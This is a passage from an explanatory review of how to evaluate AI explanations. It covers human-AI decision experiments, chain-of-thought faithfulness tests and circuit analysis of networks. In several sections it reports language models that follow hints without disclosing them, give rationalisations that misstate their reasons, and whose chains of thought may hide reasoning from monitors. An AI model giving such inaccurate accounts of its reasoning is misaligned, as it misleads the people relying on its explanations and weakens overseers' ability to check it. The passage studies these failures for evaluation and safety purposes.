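where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and r is the share of its wrong recommendations that the person rejects. Suppose explanations make the bank's officers more compliant, so that a rises from 87.5% to 95% but r falls from 50% to 20%. The effect on their accuracy depends on how good the model is:

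| Model alone | Officers with the model | Officers with the model and explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.75% | 87.5% | +3.75 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 72.5% | 65% | −7.5 points |

The officers behave the same way in every row. An experiment with a very accurate model would make the explanations look helpful, even though officers caught fewer of its mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. This makes p 100%, so any explanation that leads people to follow the advice more often improves their accuracy, and the study can't detect overreliance.

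An experiment therefore has to report a and r separately and include three comparisons. Testing people alone shows whether the model helps them, testing the model alone shows whether involving a person is worthwhile, and testing people with the model but without explanations shows what the explanations add.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had mostly used models that were much more accurate than their participants. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model and explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The anaesthetists who predicted low blood oxygen also did worse with the model's help than the model did alone. People in these studies could have improved just by following the model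 more often. Bansal and colleagues looked instead for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI had similar accuracy. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. On the review tasks, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by always following the AI.

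One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw one of several kinds of explanation:

- words or reasons supporting the AI's answer;
- words or reasons supporting its two likeliest answers;
- an adaptive version, which gave the case for the second answer only when the AI was less confident.

The highlighted words in the reviews came from LIME. For the adaptive version, the researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person. People produced all the LSAT explanations, either by adapting them from a preparation book or by writing them from scratch.

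On all three tasks, people and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone, but explanations did not improve their joint accuracy. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when participants saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words supporting its answer. That difference was not significant, and no other explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone.

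For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, much as in the middle row of the table above. For book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

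Participants still liked some of the explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with human-chosen highlights found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Comparing explanations with confidence scores is a demanding test, because people can already tell from a well-calibrated score when the AI is likely to be wrong, which leaves less for an explanation to add. The test is still reasonable, because most models can produce such a score with little extra work, and a bank has little reason to pay for explanations that only do the same job.

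### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help professionals notice that a model is biased. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written case descriptions and chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

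The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map could highlight areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, by about nine points with them. The loss was thus around two points smaller with explanations, even though these were heat maps that highlighted parts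 of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis.

The clinicians did have useful information, but to benefit from it they had to understand what the heat map represented, notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and therefore distrust the prediction. Like the husky maps that Rudin criticised, a heat map doesn't show how the model used an area, so someone who sees a highlight on a rib might assume that the model had found something in the lung behind it. Training or a plainer explanation, such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age", might have worked better, but the trial didn't test either. It also used case descriptions instead of real patients, so clinicians could not examine anyone or order another test.

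### What the experiments show on average

Single experiments disagree, so several researchers have pooled their results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analysed 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set categories. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone (7,706 participants).

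The small gain may be an overestimate, since studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. Haag also found no significant difference in effect between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. One type may still work better than another in a particular task, but designers have little reason to expect that switching types will help by itself.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger analysis and covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of this work. They measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The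 second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that the losses in that earlier analysis were concentrated in decision tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. They measured gain by comparing people who had AI with people who had none, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation and isn't directly comparable with Haag's less encouraging one. Experiments with explanations may also have used stronger AI or different tasks, and they warn that their comparison doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain.

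Results from medical studies are just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the more careful experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

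In some recent experiments outside medicine, explanations also improved decisions slightly without helping people detect more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would raise accuracy from 60% to about 63.5%. The 95% confidence interval ran from no gain to a 33% gain. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

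### When explanations help

Some effects are large even though averages don't show them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, and one with LSAT questions.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, and the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

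The other two experiments fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% and measured how often people agreed with it when it was right and found the correct answer when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call the second measure error recovery. For the puzzles, no form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. The LSAT results were very different:

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
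|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so greater compliance can't explain their improvement. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

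Readers can check a verbal argument against the question, and may spot a bad step, much more easily than they can check a written account of how shapes in a puzzle relate. This probably explains part of the difference between the tasks, but the experts' arguments could also be checked, and they helped much less. The difference may also arise because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, while the newer GPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be an error. A larger experiment should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on a gain of this size.

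Explanations can also prompt people to reconsider their own judgement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, included tasks on which the participants and the AI were both wrong at first. After participants saw the explanation for the AI's wrong answer, their judgement shifted towards the correct answer. This is an increase in r, which Bansal and colleagues had hoped to see.

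The benefit of an explanation also depends on a person's experience. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, concludes that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices. Experts may already know what an explanation contains. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, however, experts who could either do a prediction task themselves or delegate it to an AI did benefit. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. A global explanation may therefore help the bank decide which applications to send to its officers, even if local explanations do little to improve the officers' decisions on each one.

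How people use the model may matter more than what the explanation contains. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants commit to a price before they saw the model, showing its weights did no measurable harm. *Show me the evidence* lists two main ways to reduce overreliance. One is to make people consider a case for themselves, as this study did, and the other is to help them understand the system and how reliable it is. A bank could combine the two by asking officers for a provisional decision before they see f's score, then showing them the score with f's confidence. It would have to test the combination, since the extra step takes time and officers might come to treat it as a formality.

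### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that what counts as interpretable "should be defined by user behavior". Taken literally, this would mean that if officers make better loans with an explanation, the bank need not ask whether it describes f correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system illustrates the obvious objection, since its random highlights improve people's decisions without revealing anything about its reasoning.

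The reply that an explanation only needs to be useful is convincing for some purposes. An LSAT student wants the right answer and an argument she can follow. If the argument is sound, it doesn't matter to her whether GPT-5 used it to reach the answer. Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were faithful, and their conclusion about accuracy doesn't depend on whether they were.

The reply is less convincing when people can't check the explanation. Suppose the bank tests its explanations in a good year, when f is right 90% of the time. Officers follow f's advice more often, their accuracy rises by 3.75 points, and the bank adopts the explanations. A recession then cuts f's accuracy to 60%. If the officers go on accepting and rejecting its advice at the same rates, the explanations now lower their accuracy by 7.5 points. The original test was sound, but the benefit depended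 on f being accurate, and the officers can't tell from the explanations that f has become less accurate.

Faithful explanations don't always lead people to notice a model's faults either. The clinicians in Jabbour's study mostly failed to act on heat maps that highlighted irrelevant areas, and people pricing apartments overlooked a flaw they could have worked out from the model's weights. Still, an engineer can use an explanation to find a fault only if the explanation reveals it. This gives a bank that expects conditions to change a practical reason to want faithfulness as well as better decisions.

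The disagreement also depends on what counts as useful. For a regulator checking whether the model penalises older applicants, an explanation is useful only if it faithfully shows how the model uses age.

A counterfactual simulation test can check part of this directly. The bank could show people an explanation of one refusal, ask them to predict f's output if the applicant were 30 instead of 60, and check their predictions against the actual output. If explanations improve the predictions by more than practice alone would, they must contain some true information about how f responds to age. The test covers only the changes that the researchers ask about, and it can't show how f calculates its score.

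## Evaluating the explanations language models write about themselves

Suppose the bank replaces f with a large language model, which reads each application as text and can explain in words, within seconds, why it refused an applicant. Training makes language models fluent, so the explanation will read well whether or not it is true. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model explain the decisions of game-playing programs. The explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 0.14 for how well they predicted what the programs did.

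Evaluators can't apply the tests for feature attributions directly to written explanations. They can compare an attribution of −0.30 with a change in the score, but "your savings are low for a loan of this size" contains no number to compare. It also leaves out what amount would have been enough and whether a higher income would have made up for low savings. Evaluators have to work out what such a sentence implies about the model before they can check it.

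### Text before the answer and text after it

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text so far, so a chain of thought written before the answer can influence it. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe the reasons correctly. Coming before the answer does not guarantee that a chain of thought is faithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that a model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning, and then write reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

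Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it reviewed (38%) and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems (63%) presented chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. It argues that this text often differs from the real decision process, since models may use shortcuts that they don't write down.

Most of the tests can start from the same prompt: "An applicant earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and has never missed a payment. Should the bank (A) approve or (B) refuse a loan of $10,000?" Suppose the model writes, "Her savings would cover only a few months of repayments. If she lost her job, she would probably default. The answer is (B)."

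### Adding a hint

The best-known test checks whether the text mentions something that the evaluator knows affected the answer:

1. The evaluator asks the question and records the answer, (B).
2. She asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A senior loan officer thinks the answer is (A)."
3. If the model switches to (A), she infers that the hint changed its answer. She sets aside cases where it doesn't switch.
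4. She checks whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint.

If the new text reads, "Her income is steady and she has never missed a payment. The answer is (A)," the model fails, because the text leaves out the loan officer.

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful come from tests of this kind, according to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used such tests to argue that the unfaithfulness is systematic. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate answer, and found that these models often used a hint without mentioning it.

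Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking one option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed the hint did not mention it. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model checked for mentions, and it agreed with the researchers' own reading only 80% of the time.

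The result for a reasoning model depends heavily on which text the evaluator reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often each part of the output acknowledged a hint:

| Model | Thinking text | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

If the bank used GPT-OSS-120B and sent only the answer text to applicants, the applicants would almost never learn about the loan officer's opinion, although the bank's engineers could usually find it in the thinking text.

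The test works only on models that follow hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and predicts that it will get worse as models improve. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that such tests have stopped working.

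Language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. If the model approves this applicant 30% of the time without the hint, some of its switches to (A) are unrelated to the loan officer, and an explanation that doesn't mention him may be accurate. Asking the question many times with and without the hint would show how many switches the hint accounts for.

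### Cutting short or corrupting the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues changed the chain of thought instead of the question. They took a model with 175 billion parameters, collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and altered them in four ways. Applied to the loan question, the alterations would be:

- **Early answering.** The evaluator deletes everything after "Her savings would cover only a few months of repayments" and asks for an answer at once.
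- **Adding a mistake.** She changes that sentence to "Her savings would cover several years of repayments" and lets the model continue from there.
- **Filler.** She replaces the whole text with dots.
- **Paraphrasing.** She rewords the text but keeps its meaning.

If the model still answers (B) after the first two changes, it probably didn't need the reasoning. One of the real questions asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

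The results are summarised by the area over a curve that shows how often the model gives its original answer as the evaluator keeps more of the text. Suppose the model gives the same answer 70% of the time with none of the text's three sentences, 80% with one, 90% with two and 100% with all three. The area over this curve is 0.15. A larger area means the answer depends more on the text.

| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
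|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much the model's answers depended on its written reasoning did not correlate with how much that reasoning improved accuracy. For the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Filler text in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy on any task, so the extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that its exact wording carries hidden information.

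Lanham and colleagues also concluded that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Among the models they tested, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, one with 13 billion scored best. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether the pattern holds for other models. As its title suggests, high accuracy may look like unfaithfulness. On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with and without reasoning, so its two answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. Such a model must score low on faithfulness even if its reasoning is completely honest. The decline in larger models may therefore partly show that they can answer more questions without writing out their reasoning.

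Lanham and colleagues did not present any of these tests as conclusive. Each checks for one way reasoning could be unfaithful. Written reasoning can correctly describe the reasons for an answer without affecting it, or can leave out something important even when it does affect the answer.

### Omitting a cause and misstating one

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test, which checks whether an explanation mentions the hint, cannot distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. An answer depends on calculations spread across the whole network, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. Miller found that people's explanations are selective too. If the loan officer's opinion influenced an approval, "Her income is steady" may still correctly give one reason for it, but "I ignored the loan officer's opinion" would be false.

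The distinction is a good one, but an omission still misleads when the text presents the remaining reasons as sufficient. The applicant's income and payment record were the same when the model answered (B), so a reader would be wrong to take "her income is steady and she has never missed a payment" to mean that these facts were enough for the model to approve her.

To support their objection, Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One test replaces the chain of thought with dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the chains passed, and in one setting 60% did. The other test changes the model's parameters so that it unlearns one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer without a chain of thought changes. In every setting for one of the three models, at least half of the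 chains this test could assess passed. This test is lenient because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

They also gave the models more attempts. If a hint is missing only because the text is selective, another sample might include it. They generated 128 chains of thought per question, kept the n samples that followed the hint, counted the c that mentioned it, and estimated the probability that at least one of k would mention it:

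faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, more attempts made little difference. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, those omissions look more like real unfaithfulness.

Another limitation of the 0.9 figure is that a model can reach it even when most of its explanations omit the hint. If each chain of thought had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would be about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) that at least one of 16 did so. An applicant who receives one explanation would have an 87% chance of not hearing about him. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, which is useful to an engineer who can run it many times.

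Their causal analysis is stronger evidence. They found that part of a hint's influence can pass through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post, similarly argues that such texts are often not pure rationalisations. It suggests that sentences in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may not help the model reach an answer. For example, the loan officer's opinion might lead the model to write about the applicant's steady income instead of her low savings, which might then lead it to approve the loan. The text would be part of what caused the approval, but a reader would not see why the model had emphasised income.

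### Enough information for a particular check

An explanation can leave out much and still help someone looking for one specific problem. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR considers an accurate record of every step a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that involve planning or several steps.

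A bank that wants to know whether its model uses applicants' ages needs the model's chain of thought to mention age whenever age changes the decision, even if it doesn't fully explain the decision. To test this, the bank could find applications where changing only the age reverses the decision, and count how many of the chains of thought mention age. It should also count how often the chain of thought mentions age when age made no difference, since too many false alarms would make the check impractical.

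A good result would apply only to that check and to the text the bank had examined. In the *Lie to Me* experiment, someone looking for hints would have found most of them in GPT-OSS-120B's thinking text but none in its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also raises the problem that nobody knows how far results from ordinary questions carry over to cases where a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning.

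### Predicting answers to altered questions

The tests described so far require a known hint or access to the chain of thought. Counterfactual simulation requires neither, so it also works for justifications that someone requests after the model answers. Suppose the model refuses the applicant and writes, "Applicants need savings that cover at least six months of repayments." A reader can infer that the model would also refuse someone with the same savings and a higher income, and the evaluator can check this by giving the model that application.

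Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into two measures. Language models first wrote altered questions that each explanation seemed to answer. Human annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is

number of implied answers that match the model's actual answers / number of questions with an implied answer.

Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation applies to, so an explanation that applies to a wider range of cases scores higher. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because Muslims don't commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered "no". The explanation was factually correct but gave a false picture of how GPT-4 would answer.

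On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's of 81% to 84%. Chains of thought were no more precise overall than justifications requested after the answer. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), although annotators agreed moderately about plausibility (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

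To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made the model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect badly wrong explanations. But they did not test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that comparison, with language models as the predictors. The researchers calculate

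normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. To keep the alterations realistic, the study used pairs of similar records from real datasets. Most pairs differed in one or two features. The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

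Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer consistently. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a normalised gain of only an estimated 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

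The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. They see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which is plausible. The other models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was information that a capable outsider could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

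Averages also hide explanations that mislead. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Language models as simulators

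Simulation tests with people are slow and expensive, so most of this research uses language models to make the predictions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The evidence is weaker for one of their two tasks, choosing the better of two replies, because the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had both people and language models make predictions before and after seeing explanations, and found that the explanations improved the predictions.

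The choice of simulator can determine whether explanations appear to help or hurt predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five simulators that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations by two ordinary Qwen models did not improve the simulators' predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong.

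Nobody can predict the exact words a model will use when it writes free text, so an evaluator has to test what the text contains rather than how it is worded. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how it will phrase this.

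Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, in which a language model explains another model. They trained three programs to play an open-world game with different preferences: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each explanation, an evaluating language model writes five predictions about what the program would do if the game's state were different. The researchers then change the state, run the program and score the explanation by the share of correct predictions.

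The best existing approach scored 0.20, and the paper's own method scored 0.46. The method splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones on the program, and removes or rewrites those that fail. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running these tests scored only 0.18. The comparison somewhat favours the paper's method, because the method and the benchmark check claims in much the same way, by changing the game and observing the program.

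A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. Kim and colleagues caution that each explanation is tested on its own set of predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. They recommend reading the score alongside a measure of how informative the explanation is, and using the score only to compare methods under the same evaluator.

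The benchmark uses a game because, with familiar tables of data, a simulator can often predict a model's answers just by knowing the task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used such tables, so this concern applies to it. Its comparison with other models' explanations addresses the concern, but also suggests that only the smaller part of the gain is specific to the model.

### Metrics that disagree about the same explanation

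Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two faithfulness metrics on the same written justifications. One is the faithfulness score from a framework called LExT, which averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generates from it;
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation supports a different one;
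- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the evaluator removes important words from the question.

The other metric, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues, is a self-consistency check. The model edits its explanation to support a different answer, then reads the edited version in a separate session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

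On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics disagreed on 48.3% of explanations on average across four models. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B. Across all six datasets, the average was 50.4%.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers turned the LExT score into a yes-or-no label. They meant to label only the highest-scoring quarter of explanations faithful. If 60% of explanations had passed the other metric, the two metrics would have disagreed on at least 35% of cases, however similarly they ranked the explanations. The labels also don't match the stated cut-off well. Of Llama-70B's 310 explanations for ECQA, 131 passed LExT and failed the other test, while a quarter of 310 is only about 78. Tied scores could explain this.

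The metrics also measure different things, and neither directly tests why the model gave its original answer. If the bank's model refused the applicant because of her age but wrote that her savings were too low, the evaluator could change the explanation to "her savings are high enough" and show it to the model again. A model influenced by the edited explanation would switch to approval and pass the self-consistency check, even though its original explanation was false.

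Dhaini and colleagues used the explanations that scored highest on different metrics as worked examples in prompts, and the choice of metric affected accuracy. Mistral-7B solved 48.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with randomly chosen explanations, 43.0% with those that scored highest for faithfulness on LExT, and 8.2% with those that scored highest on the self-consistency check.

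## Evaluating explanations of a network's internal parts

If the bank's engineers can't rely on what the model writes about itself, they can study its calculations instead. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which components inside a network compute an output, and how. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete explanation as an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow, together with a mapping that specifies where in the network each step happens. A list of what each unit responds to isn't enough, because it describes the units in isolation, while most behaviour comes from many components working together (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A circuit is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

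Explanations of a network's internal parts are post-hoc, but they describe how the model works. They are usually neither local nor global, since a circuit covers one narrow behaviour across many inputs. A circuit for refusals over missed payments would not explain refusals over low income.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. The explanation must be about the network rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. A decision tree used as a stand-in for the network fails these conditions because its branches need not correspond to anything in the network.

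### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for circuits. Let F(C) be how well circuit C performs the behaviour when researchers remove everything else, and F(M) how well the whole model M performs it. C \ K is C without the components in set K.

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
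- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model still perform alike after the same damage, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every component v makes a difference in some situation, so there is a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose the bank's network takes 10 points off the score of anyone over 60. Units A and B each detect applicants over 60, and the network applies the penalty if either is active. Unit D tracks the day of the week and has no effect on the penalty. F is the size of the penalty.

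| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, the penalty is 10 | No: without A, the circuit's penalty is 0 but the model's is still 10 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once B is gone, removing A cuts the penalty from 10 to 0 |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes the penalty |

A bank that relied on the first circuit might disable A and tell the regulator that the penalty was gone, even though B still applied it. A test of minimality has to cover sets of components because removing A or B alone changes nothing.

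Checking completeness fully is rarely possible. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers test a sample.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied their criteria to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. They studied how the model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name (here, Mary) minus its score for the other name (John). The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

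"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the model's output. It replaced each attention head's signal with the one that head produced for a sentence with different names, then checked whether the answer changed. It identified 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains.

With everything outside the circuit removed, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Each head in the circuit also passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

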